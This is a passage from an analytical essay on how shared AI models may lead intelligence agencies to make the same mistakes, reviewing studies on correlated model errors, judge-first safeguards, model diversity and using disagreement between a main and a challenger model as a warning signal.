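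Their editing experiment avoids this problem. They gave 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed, to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All three models shifted the meaning in a similar direction, even when instructed to make minimal edits. The students' own revisions were smaller and more varied. One student had argued that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps" America was not ready for self-driving cars. A model instructed to correct only the grammar removed "perhaps" and wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. In an intelligence assessment, that edit would change both the level of certainty and the reason for the judgement.

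These were small, cheap models, and better ones may edit more faithfully. But people may also come to believe what a model writes for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which writing with a chatbot shifted both the opinions in people's text and their own opinions towards those the model suggested.

None of these experiments tested analysts from separate agencies, who bring their own specialities and sources. But the results do make it plausible that two analysts could reach similar judgements without talking to each other.

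### Expert forecasts after ChatGPT

Spiro looked for the same effect outside the laboratory, in forecasts on Metaculus. The study used 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the community's last forecast before 1 November 2022 with its first after 1 February 2023, and tested whether the community had moved towards the models' forecast.

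The community's forecasts had moved slightly towards the models', with a correlation of 0.20. But forecasters also move towards the truth as news comes in, so they will tend to move towards a model that is often right. After Spiro adjusted for this, the community had moved only about 2 per cent of the way towards the models, a shift not statistically distinguishable from zero. If the community had given an event a 30 per cent chance and the models 70 per cent, this would be a shift of about one percentage point, with a margin of error from one point away from the models to three points towards them.

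One interpretation is that the danger remains unproven. A large community of forecasters showed no detectable sign of copying AI models, even though models with strongly correlated errors had become available to everyone. Anyone who claims that AI is already making experts think alike would need to explain this result.

The other interpretation is that the test was too weak to reliably detect a real effect. If the true effect were as large as the one Spiro measured, a study of this size would have only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting it. Spiro estimates that about 500 questions would be needed. The second forecast also came only about two months after ChatGPT's launch, before the models in the study existed and when few people can have been using ChatGPT for forecasting.

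The forecasters were also unusually skilled. Their combined forecasts were much more accurate than the models', so they had little reason to copy the models. Because the community forecast is a median, it would hardly have moved if a minority had copied them. Analysts may be just as careful, but their employers will put a model into their daily software, and today's models forecast far better than those Spiro tested. The study is therefore very weak evidence of what is happening inside agencies in 2026.

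Spiro also compared the kinds of question on which people and models overestimated the chance of an event. On questions settled before ChatGPT's launch, the two patterns were very similar across five subjects, with a correlation of 0.87. Both overestimated by about 25 percentage points on technology, for example. For later questions, the correlation was −0.28. Spiro concludes that the models probably inherited human biases from their training data rather than introducing new ones.

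If so, a model could make analysts more confident in a mistake they were already inclined to make. But the evidence is thin, because each correlation rests on only five subjects, and one of them, technology, had just eight later questions. The change from 0.87 to −0.28 could easily be chance. The models' pattern also appears to combine both periods, with about three-quarters of the questions coming from the earlier one. Events that happened to surprise everyone in that period would have made the models and the earlier forecasters look alike.

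An agency could get a more direct answer by giving about 30 of its own analysts a complete set of reports on an old case, and another 30 the same reports with an AI summary that omits an important one. If 20 per cent of the first group and 55 per cent of the second reached the wrong judgement, a test of this size would detect the difference about four times in five. The agency should repeat the test with several cases, since analysts may find one omission unusually easy or hard to spot.

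### Writing down a judgement before seeing the AI's

The simplest safeguard is for analysts to record their own view before they see any AI output, including summaries. Half a page would be enough for a likelihood, the main reasons, the best alternative and the most important reports. In the invented example, the summary left out the blood order, so a judgement written after reading it would have missed the order too.

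There is reasonable evidence that the order matters. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which both doctors and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on AI after making their own decision.

However, people who judge first can still move towards the AI's answer afterwards. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an estimate, saw the AI's and then gave a final one. On average they moved about halfway to the AI's figure, whether this made their estimate better or worse, and the effect appeared stronger under time pressure.

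Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, found no overall gain in accuracy from having doctors make their own judgement before seeing the AI's. Seventy doctors worked on difficult cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 per cent and those who judged first scored 82 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors without AI scored 75 per cent. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better, by about 9 percentage points.

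The AI scored close to 90 per cent on its own, so following it was usually the right choice in this trial. The result is a good argument against making analysts judge first on every routine task. But the trial measured the accuracy of individual doctors, not whether they made the same mistakes. For competitive analysis, a judgement written before consulting the model is useful even if the analyst later abandons it, because agencies can compare their initial views at a coordination meeting.

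The doctors who judged first took 57 seconds longer per case on average, or 92 seconds after the researchers excluded participants who had not followed the instructions. That is an increase of 9 to 15 per cent. An analyst might need half an hour to write the note, and much longer to read full reports instead of summaries.

Analysts should not paste their judgement into the model when they ask for a second opinion, because they may get their own view back and mistake it for confirmation. In a sample of the trial's cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when it was given the doctor's answers and 3 per cent when it was not, even though Everett and colleagues had told the AI to analyse the case independently first.

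### A team that works without AI

On a few important questions, a small team could do the whole assessment without AI. It would need the original reports and an ordinary search tool, because material already sorted or translated by a model could contain the model's mistakes. No published experiment appears to have tested such a team as a check on shared AI errors, so the case for it rests mainly on the reasoning behind competitive analysis.

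The team would probably be slower and, on average, less accurate. The soldiers without AI in Nitzl and colleagues' experiment did worse in the same 30 minutes, and the doctors without it in the diagnosis trial also did worse. The seven experienced analysts who worked without AI or a time limit took an average of 3 hours 49 minutes, which shows that careful reading of only 50 articles can take half a working day. AI would not necessarily have cut their work to 30 minutes, because the students with AI were less experienced and had to stop when the time ran out.

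Suppose an agency assigns three analysts to each of 12 questions a year, for five days each. That comes to 180 working days, a little less than one full-time analyst works in a year. The agency would do well to choose most of the questions based on how much harm a unanimous mistake could do, and a few at random. The random ones would show how often the team disagrees with AI-assisted analysts on ordinary work and, over time, which side tends to be right.

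Switching off the software may not be enough to make the team independent. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who had received biased AI recommendations later reproduced the bias when working alone. The agency should therefore choose people who have not already studied the question with the model. It shouldn't choose them for their opposition to the prevailing view, which was the mistake made with Team B.

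### Reading the sources directly

Analysts can also read the original reports behind each key judgement, and are more likely to do so if it is easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that an AI's explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. A link to the exact passage would therefore probably be more useful than a long explanation from the model of why its answer is right.

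The original wording can also help an analyst judge a source. In Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026), the computer scientist Morteza Dehghani warns that AI rewriting removes clues about who the author is. A smooth summary might have left out the small details that made some officials suspicious of Curveball.

In the invented example, analysts who read only the reports that the model cited would have missed the blood order, which it did not cite. Analysts should also read a random sample of the reports that the model left out. At the first agency, the model omitted 28 of the 40 reports, so an analyst who read a random seven of those would have had a 25 per cent chance of finding the blood order. If the model omitted the same 28 reports at three agencies, and each agency took its own random sample of seven, the chance that at least one would find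 it rises to 58 per cent. At five minutes a report, each agency would spend 35 minutes on the sample and about an hour on the 12 reports that the model cited.

This would be impractical with thousands of reports, so the agency would have to sample from those closest to the subject or run a separate keyword search for things the model might miss, such as medical supplies.

### Disclosing what the AI contributed

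Even if agencies record AI contributions, as Pfaff recommends, a simple label might achieve little. Participants in the annotation experiment knew that the suggestions came from an AI, and those with more favourable attitudes to AI were less likely to correct the wrong ones.

A more useful disclosure would state which model version the analyst used, at which steps, and which reports the analyst read in full. If the two agencies in the example had brought this information to the coordination meeting, the chair could have seen that both had used the same model to summarise the evidence, and asked someone to check the claim about medical preparations. Software could record most of this information automatically. Filling in a form by hand might take ten minutes per assessment, but analysts in a hurry may do it carelessly, so the agency should check a sample of the forms against the software's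 logs.

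## Choosing which models go to which agencies

If agencies disclose which models they used, the chair of a coordination meeting can discover that two of them relied on the same model, but only after both have finished their work. A government could instead decide in advance which models go to which agencies or tasks. To choose well, it has to weigh the accuracy of each agency's work against the risk that all of them will be wrong together, and include the cost of buying extra models, securing them and training staff to use them.

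### Four arrangements

Every agency could use the best model available. Each agency could instead use a model from a different developer, or combine the answers of several models. Or all the agencies could share one model and have a separate "challenger" model answer the same question whenever a major judgement depends on it.

Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions and are wrong 10, 12 and 14 per cent of the time. A common cause makes all three wrong on 5 per cent of the questions, and their other errors are independent. Three agencies on separate networks adopt their models' answers, and a central team runs the second-best model as the challenger.

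| Arrangement | Average agency is wrong | Wrong, and no agency or challenger disagrees | Models to vet | Installations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model for all | 10% | 10% | 1 | 3 |
| A different developer's model for each | 12% | 5.0% | 3 | 3 |
| All three models in each agency, which takes the majority answer | 6.4% | 6.4% | 3 | 9 |
| Best model for all, plus a challenger | 10% | 5.4% where the challenger checks, 10% elsewhere | 2 | 4 |

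In this example, agencies are most accurate when each has all three models. But every agency then gets the same majority answer, so none ever dissents. If each agency has just one of the three models, a customer who follows the majority of agencies is also wrong 6.4 per cent of the time, but can see when one agency disagrees.

These results depend on how many errors the models share. If something misled all three models on 9 per cent of questions instead of 5, giving each agency a different model would reduce unanimous mistakes only from 10 to 9 per cent. The average agency would still be wrong 12 per cent of the time.

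Each extra model needs its own security review and updates, and takes up scarce chips on the classified networks. There is little public evidence of how heavy this burden is. *AI in Government*, an opinion post by prue (2025), argues that even the leading developers struggle to meet the security needs of government work, and that smaller ones would need public money to do so. A single model is easier to protect, but tampering with it would affect every agency.

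The same post recommends following a precedent from the 1960s to the 1980s, when the Pentagon required that at least two plants be able to make its critical computer chips. That precedent is good for securing supply but poor for getting independent judgements, because the second plant's chips had to work just like the first's.

Training is simplest with one model, since the agencies can share a course and analysts who change agency already know the model's weaknesses. If each agency has its own model, analysts who move have to learn a new one. With three models in every agency, everyone has to learn the tendencies of all three and what to do when their answers differ. A challenger model requires special training only for the small team that runs it.

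Judged on cost and security, the shared model with a challenger is therefore the best way to get some independence. But it has a weakness that the table doesn't show. An agency with a different model can dissent from a joint assessment, whereas a challenger has no vote, and its objection is useful only if somebody follows it up.

### Can a better shared model make everyone worse off?

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) made a mathematical argument against giving everyone the best model. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, they proved that a more accurate algorithm can worsen a group's decisions even though each member is right to adopt it.

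In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available, who always accepts.

The proof needs two conditions. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top person in each ranking must still be better, on average, than the person ranked second. The other condition is that the firm that hires second must do better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking, because better people are then left. Under these conditions, however accurate the human evaluators are, there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm does better to use whatever the other does, even though the two firms together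 would hire better people if both used human evaluators.

This is because a second firm that uses the same ranking as the first gets whoever is second on the list, along with any mistakes in it. If the second firm uses an independent ranking, it has another chance to notice a good candidate whom the first ranking placed too low.

The loss can be tiny. In one example, two firms hire from three candidates worth 3, 2 and 1, using a standard model of noisy rankings that Kleinberg and Raghavan also discuss. If human evaluators put the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time and the algorithm does so 60 per cent of the time, each firm gains by choosing the algorithm. The two people hired are then worth an average of 4.47 in total, compared with 4.48 if both firms had used human evaluators. If the algorithm picks the best candidate more than about 61 per cent of the time, the two hires are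 worth more in total when both firms use it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market, also concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare in that market.

The theorem's most important assumption, that each candidate can work for only one firm, has no equivalent in intelligence assessments. Any number of agencies can reach the same correct judgement, and an agency loses nothing if another reached it first. The theorem is therefore no reason to think that a more accurate shared model would make estimates worse on average.

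Other assumptions are doubtful too. Kleinberg and Raghavan treat human evaluators as independent of each other, but analysts were not independent when they assessed Iraq's weapons. The firms in their model follow a single ranking mechanically, while analysts can combine a model's answer with their own. Kleinberg and Raghavan also add up the firms' results, whereas a government may care much more about a mistake that every agency makes than about three separate ones.

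The theorem fits better when agencies divide up work. Suppose two agencies have 50 leads, can each pursue one and agree not to pursue the same one. The first agency's choice is then unavailable to the second, like a candidate whom another firm has hired. If both agencies use the same model's list, the second gets the lead that the model ranked second, but a separate ranking might find one that the model undervalued. This is a reason to vary the models that sort leads. There is a different reason to vary the models that help write estimates, which is that agencies may then catch each other's mistakes.

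### How much a mix gains from averaging

If an agency averages the estimates of several models, its gain depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. For *n* equally accurate models, with the same error correlation *r* between every pair, the effective number of models is:

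effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from comparing variances. Averaging *n* independent estimates divides the error variance by *n*, but if the errors are correlated, averaging divides it only by the effective number.

| Error correlation | 3 models | 10 models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 0.77 | 1.18 | 1.26 | 1.30 |

Spiro's figure of 0.77 is the average correlation between three models' forecast errors. Its use as a measure of shared bias is disputed because part of it reflects chance. Averaging the forecasts can't remove chance, so the equivalent figure of 1.18 independent models is a fair measure of how little an agency would gain by averaging them, but it overstates how similar the models' judgement is. By the rough estimate given earlier, chance made up at most half of their error. The correlation between their misjudgements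 alone would then be between 0.55 and 0.77, and the three models would count as 1.2 to 1.4 independent ones.

Estimation questions avoid much of this problem because the right answer is a fixed quantity, not a future event. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that the errors of 15 small models on such questions had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by methods that give less weight to extreme values. Averaging all 15 models' answers barely reduced their bias, but would have cut it to about a quarter if their errors had been independent.

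*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. The models answered questions such as whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the nine models counted as 2.18 independent judges. All nine agreed on 319 questions and were right on 90.9 per cent of those, whereas nine independent judges who agreed would almost never have been wrong. Simulated panels of ten people counted as 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on Kohli's three sets of questions.

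| Kohli's question set | Majority of nine models is right | Best single model is right |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

Identifying the best single model requires knowing the correct answers, so an agency may not be able to match the right-hand column. Panels also sometimes beat the best single model. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts judged labels for online shopping. The panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, yet it beat every one of its members. An agency that wants several models for accuracy should check that the combination beats its best model on its own kind of question.

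### When a weaker model is worth having

The formula assumes equally accurate models. Suppose one model has an error variance of 1, another has 1.5, and an agency weights them equally. The variance of the average is (1 + 1.5 + 2r√1.5) ÷ 4, where r is the correlation between their errors. If r is 0.3, the variance is 0.81, so adding the weaker model helps. If r is 0.8, the variance rises to 1.11, and the agency would do better to use the stronger model alone. Adding the weaker model reduces the variance only when r is below about 0.61.

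Better weights would prevent the harm but might leave no benefit. At a correlation of 0.8, the best possible weighting gives the weaker model about 4 per cent of the total weight and reduces the variance by less than 0.1 per cent.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) proved in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* that picking the most accurate models for a team is the best policy if their errors are independent, but correlation can make another combination better. They also calculated a minimum error rate that adding models cannot reduce. By their formula, if each model is right 80 per cent of the time and a common factor gives the models' underlying tendencies to err a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of models will together be wrong about 12 per cent of the time.

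Their own method chooses models one at a time, picking whichever adds the most information about the right answer to what the models already chosen provide. On three sets of questions, it did better than picking the most accurate models.

Aitchison and colleagues, for example, looked for the best way to divide five forecasts among five models. The best combination took two forecasts from a specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate by itself, but leaving it out lowered the combined score by about 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other. The study had only 113 questions and gave no margins of error, so the ranking of these effects is more reliable than their sizes.

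A model that adds nothing to an average may still make a good challenger, because the challenger's job is to expose errors and its answer never goes into an average. In the example of the four arrangements, the shared model gets 10 per cent of questions wrong. The second-best model disagrees with it on 4.6 per cent of all questions when it is wrong, and the weakest model would do so on 4.5 per cent. But the weakest model would also object more often when the shared model is right, on 8.5 per cent of all questions instead of 6.6, and each false alarm takes up analysts' time.

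### Separate teams and the same hard problems

Software engineers faced the same problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer compares the results. The Airbus A310 had two programs for its flap and slat controls, and if they disagreed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected. *N* versions cost about *N* times as much as one, which limited the method's use (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming*, 2026).

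The calculations behind the method assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) with 27 students at two universities, in Virginia and California. Each student wrote a program that decided from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and was told not to discuss it with the others. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on a million more.

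Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This is mathematically sound but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Distance did not prevent shared faults, which turned up at both universities. Even the program by the student with the most experience of such systems had several faults in common with others.

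Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not apply to other programs, and they did not conclude that the method was useless. They expected that most projects could afford duplication only for their most critical functions. Saving the challenger for major judgements follows the same logic.

They also suggested that testing might remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones. Something similar could happen with language models if developers fix the mistakes that standard tests reveal but not the ones those tests miss. That might help explain why Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, but nobody has shown that it does.

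Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programmers could work separately and still fail together. For each input, they considered the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. If this share is 40 per cent, two programmers chosen at random will both fail on that input 16 per cent of the time. Averaged over all inputs:

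chance that both fail = (average failure rate)² + variance of the failure rate across inputs

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so separate programs fail independently only in that case. In the earlier example of easy and hard questions, the joint error rate calculated from accuracy alone is 6.25 per cent, but the actual rate is 10.25 per cent because of the variance.

The calculation changes if two models find different questions hard. Suppose one is wrong on 45 per cent of the first half of the questions and 5 per cent of the second, and the other has the opposite pattern. Each is wrong on 25 per cent overall. If their errors are independent within each half, both are wrong on only 2.25 per cent of all questions, compared with 6.25 per cent if their errors were independent overall. A government should look for such a pair, but two developers working separately will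 not necessarily produce one.

### What training can change

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) asked whether someone with only one set of training data can produce several models that rarely fail together. Their answer depends on where the errors come from.

Some errors come from random choices made during training. Training more models on the same data with new random choices can guard against these errors, because the chance that all the models fail falls exponentially as their number grows. The proof of this result assumes a stable training method, meaning that models trained with the same random choices on different samples of data would usually give the same answer.

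Other errors occur because the data lack the necessary examples, and retraining on the same data will not fix them. If one report in 1,000 describes a certain kind of deception, a random sample of 1,000 reports has a 37 per cent chance of containing no example, and every model trained on a sample without one will have the same gap. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent takes a sample of about 4,600 reports.

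Splitting the training data between models can also help. In some settings, the chance that two models trained on different halves of the data are both wrong is lower than the chance that one model trained on all of it is wrong, though each of the two may well be less accurate on its own.

Cohen and colleagues also considered models built on the same base model. Suppose a base model is equally likely to be good or bad for a given question, and the finished model has a 10 per cent chance of error if the base is good and a 50 per cent chance if it is bad. Two models with separate base models would both be wrong 9 per cent of the time. Two models that share a base model would both be wrong 13 per cent of the time, even if the rest of their development is independent.

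These results concern simple yes-or-no classifiers, and intelligence agencies do not train frontier models from scratch, though they may fine-tune them. Two agencies that fine-tuned the same model on different halves of their past reports would probably share fewer errors than two that used the whole archive, but the base model's blind spots could remain in both. If neither half includes a case of an army disguising an invasion as an exercise, neither agency's model will learn about that tactic from fine-tuning.

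### What makes models differ in practice

Choosing models from different developers reduces shared errors somewhat, but how much varies with the task. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 between families. Kohli found a much smaller gap, about 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them. Each of Kohli's three most similar pairs combined models from different developers: Claude and Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude, and Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven developers, the effective number fell from 2.18 to 1.93. This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that accuracy mattered more than the developer on one large set of questions.

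Differences in training data should matter a good deal in theory, as Cohen and colleagues' work suggests. These differences are hard to check in commercial models because developers keep most of the details secret. Aitchison and colleagues think Grok 4's forecasts may have stood out because its early training was distinct, but they did not test this.

*Country of origin.* Indirect evidence gives little reason to expect that models from different countries will make different errors. The Chinese model Kimi K2.5 made forecasts much like those of its American rivals, and one of Kohli's most similar pairs was French and Chinese, though neither study was designed to isolate the effect of nationality. American agencies are unlikely to let a Chinese model work on secret intelligence, so a model from an allied country is the more realistic option. An agency would have to run its own test to find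 out whether such a model differs from American ones.

*Fine-tuning* looks more promising. The fine-tuned model in Aitchison and colleagues' study started as gpt-oss-120b, from the same developer as GPT-5, yet its forecasts were unusually different from those of the leading models. Mixing it with GPT-5 and Gemini raised the score by up to about 2.7 points, whereas mixing only GPT-5 and Gemini raised it by at most 0.6. But the researchers did not include the original gpt-oss-120b for comparison, so its forecasts may already have been different before fine-tuning.

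Two agencies that use the same model with separate collections of evidence may disagree for better reasons than two that use different models with the same collection. Aitchison and colleagues gave every model the same research on each question, and Kohli gave every model the same text, so neither study can show how much separate evidence would help. The best reason to expect it to help is the dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes, in which the Energy Department had measurements that other analysts lacked.

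Rewording the prompt seems to do very little to make models' answers more independent. Kohli changed the wording, reversed the order of the possible answers and made the models' output more random, and the effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94. These were short classification questions, and a prompt that assigns a model to argue for a particular hypothesis might have a larger effect. Still, an agency should not count one model with three prompts as three opinions.

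### A selection procedure

An office that does not draft the assessments should run the selection, using the tests of shared error described earlier.

1. **Decide which tasks need variety.** Start with those that feed joint assessments, such as sorting reports, proposing hypotheses and drafting key judgements. For routine work, such as correcting grammar, the agencies can share whatever is accurate and cheap.
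2. **Set minimum standards for accuracy and security**, and drop the models that fail. A model that is different only because it makes more mistakes is not worth having.
3. **Test the remaining models on the same questions and evidence**, including any versions that agencies have fine-tuned. Then repeat the test with each agency's own documents and prompts.
4. **Choose the most accurate model as the shared one.** For each of the others, count how many of the shared model's errors it avoids and how often it objects when the shared model is right. Give more weight to errors that could do serious harm.
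5. **Choose the challenger from those counts**, not from the developer's name or country. In a test of 300 questions, a shared model that is wrong 10 per cent of the time makes only 30 errors. If a candidate avoids 15 of them, its true rate could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds, so a rival that avoids 13 may be just as good. Check the winner on new questions, because the best score in any test is partly luck.
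6. **Decide whether any agency should have a different main model.** Compare the accuracy it would lose with the fall in unanimous errors, and agree beforehand how many ordinary errors the government would accept to avoid one unanimous error. If two models share nearly all their errors, the agency should keep the better one and look for separate evidence instead.
7. **Assign the backups at the same time.** Otherwise an agency that loses its own model may switch to the one that everybody else uses. Repeat steps 3 to 6 whenever a supplier replaces a model.

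For most governments, the sensible starting point is probably one shared model with a challenger for major judgements, because this adds only one model and one installation. Agencies with their own specialists and evidence, as the Energy Department had in 2002, are the best candidates for a different main model. NSPM-11 already directs American agencies to make it easy to bring in models from several vendors, so they should have alternatives to test.

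## Using disagreement between models as a warning

A challenger model helps only if someone notices when it disagrees with the shared model and finds out why. A disagreement signal is a warning that models given the same question and evidence have reached materially different answers. It can catch errors that an agency with one model would miss, but not errors that both models make.

### Running the comparison

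In the earlier invented example of a possible invasion, the shared model's summary left out an order for fresh blood. A challenger would therefore have to read all 40 original reports instead of that summary. The procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the question and the evidence. "Will troops cross the border by 30 June?" has a checkable answer. Both models get the same reports, up to the same date, with the same instructions.
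2. Run each model about five times, and show neither of them the other's answers. The analyst should already have written down a judgement.
3. Compare the models' probabilities, their main reasons and the reports they cite.
4. Apply a threshold that the agency set in advance.
5. Send every case above the threshold to a named reviewer, who did not work on the draft and has to reply in writing before the coordination meeting.
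6. Record what the reviewer found and, later, what actually happened.

Suppose the shared model puts the chance of invasion at 25 per cent on average and the challenger puts it at 60. Under Directive 203 the first is "unlikely" and the second "likely". The agency could flag every gap of 20 points or more, but a model that answers the same question twice often gives two different figures, so some gaps will be chance. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, allow for this in written answers by subtracting one model's disagreement with itself. For probabilities, the equivalent is:

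excess disagreement = average gap between the two models' answers − average gap between the first model's own repeated answers

If two runs of the shared model differ by 6 points on average, and a run of the shared model differs from a run of the challenger by 35, the excess is 29 points.

Agencies should compare the models' reasons even when the probabilities match. Two models may agree for unrelated reasons, as the CIA and the Energy Department did about Iraq's nuclear programme in 2002, and this should also trigger a warning.

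*DiscoUQ* (2026) analyses disagreements among AI agents by scoring how far the two sides cite the same evidence, how much new information the minority adds, and how sound the minority's argument is. The reviewer might look for the same things. In the example, the challenger would score highly on new information because it cites the blood order.

Disagreement between models shows the reviewer where to look, but not which model is right. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) likewise treats disagreements as a queue of cases for specialists to check against the official sources.

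### Finding out why the models disagree

Many disagreements have nothing to do with the evidence. An assistant can rule out the most common causes before the case reaches the reviewer.

| Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|
| Different prompts | Give both models exactly the same wording, then reword it for both and see whether the gap remains |
| Random variation | Compare the gap with the spread of each model's repeated answers |
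| A refusal | Record it as a missing answer, and ask another approved model |
| Different knowledge cut-off dates | Add the missing fact to the evidence and run both models again |
| A fixed habit | Give the model similar cases in which the evidence points the other way |
| The evidence itself | Find the report that one model used and the other ignored or read differently |

A system that counts only conflicting answers will miss refusals. If the challenger refuses to discuss chemical weapons, for example, the system will show no disagreement on any question about them, and the agency would not know that it had no check on that subject.

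A model's knowledge cut-off is the date its training data end. If a country's president lost power between the two models' cut-off dates, the models may disagree about that country's intentions because one of them bases its answer on the former president.

*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) asked models whether conflicts would escalate. On 210 cases from seven countries whose conflicts get little coverage, such as Burkina Faso and Yemen, a Llama model predicted escalation every time. For the heavily covered conflicts, GPT-4o always predicted no escalation. If one of these models were the challenger, analysts could learn nothing about the evidence from its agreement or disagreement on those cases, because it would have given the same answer whatever the evidence showed.

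### How many errors a flag can catch

Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 20 per cent of the time. On any question where they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. How often that happens depends on *r*, the correlation between their errors:

chance that both are wrong = (error rate)² + *r* × error rate × (1 − error rate)

If two models are each wrong on 20 per cent of questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong on 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16, or 13.6 per cent, of questions. The first model is wrong alone on the remaining 6.4 per cent, and disagreement can reveal only those of its errors.

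| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.6 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models disagree | 32% | 12.8% | 0% |
| First model's errors that raise a flag | 80% | 32% | 0% |
| Flags where the first model was right | Half | Half | No flags |
| Agreed answers that are wrong | 5.9% | 15.6% | 20% |

The second row follows a simple rule when the models are equally accurate:

share of errors flagged = (1 − error rate) × (1 − correlation)

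The two models are equally likely to be wrong, so the first model was right in half of the flagged cases. These false alarms still point to a real error, but the challenger made it, and it would never have reached the assessment.

If the correlation between the models' errors is 0.6, disagreement raises the chance that the first model is wrong from 20 per cent to 50, which is a good reason to read the evidence again. Agreement lowers it only from 20 per cent to 15.6. In 1,000 judgements the first model would make 200 errors, and the second model would agree with 136 of them. An official who says "we ran a second model and it agreed" is therefore offering very little extra assurance. Agreement is even weaker evidence if both models used the same search index.

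A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for today's best models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to pick the better of two answers. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time on one set of questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. On a second set, about safety, the average correlation was 0.60. Across all six frontier models tested, adjusting for how hard each question was for smaller models left the correlation almost unchanged on the first set and lowered it only slightly on the second. Difficulty, at least for smaller models, therefore does not explain most of the overlap in errors.

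The strong models' errors had a correlation of only about 0.07 with those of small, freely available models. A small model might therefore seem a better challenger, but it was right only about 66 per cent of the time. These figures give a rough comparison for a main model that is wrong 8 per cent of the time:

| Challenger | Main model's errors that raise a flag | Questions that raise a flag | Flags where the main model was right |
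|---|---|---|---|
| Another strong model | 40% | 6% | 50% |
| A small model | 55% | 35% | 87% |

The small model would catch more errors but raise more than five times as many flags. That many flags might be acceptable for a few judgements about war, but not for daily reporting.

### Whether disagreement predicts error in practice

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) gave the same questions to Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each model worked alone, and Liu took the most common answer as the panel's. If any disagreement among the four is treated as a warning, the published results imply the detection and false-alarm rates in the first three rows of the table below.

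The last row comes from *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), in which GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen marked about 1,000 short answers. The row shows how well disagreement among the three models would have exposed GPT's mistakes.

| Task | Questions flagged | Errors that raised a flag | Flags where the answer was right | Unflagged answers that were wrong |
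|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 15% | 91% | 73% | 0.5% |
| Graduate-level science | 87% | 95% | 31% | 23% |
| General knowledge | 52% | 74% | 23% | 30% |
| Marking short answers | 16% | 42% | 58% | 11% |

Disagreement between models was a very useful warning in mathematics, where a reviewer who checked only the flagged answers, 15 per cent of the total, would have found 91 per cent of the errors. It was of little use in science, because the models disagreed on nearly everything. A reviewer would have had to check 87 per cent of the science answers to find 95 per cent of the errors, and checking the same number at random would have found about 87 per cent.

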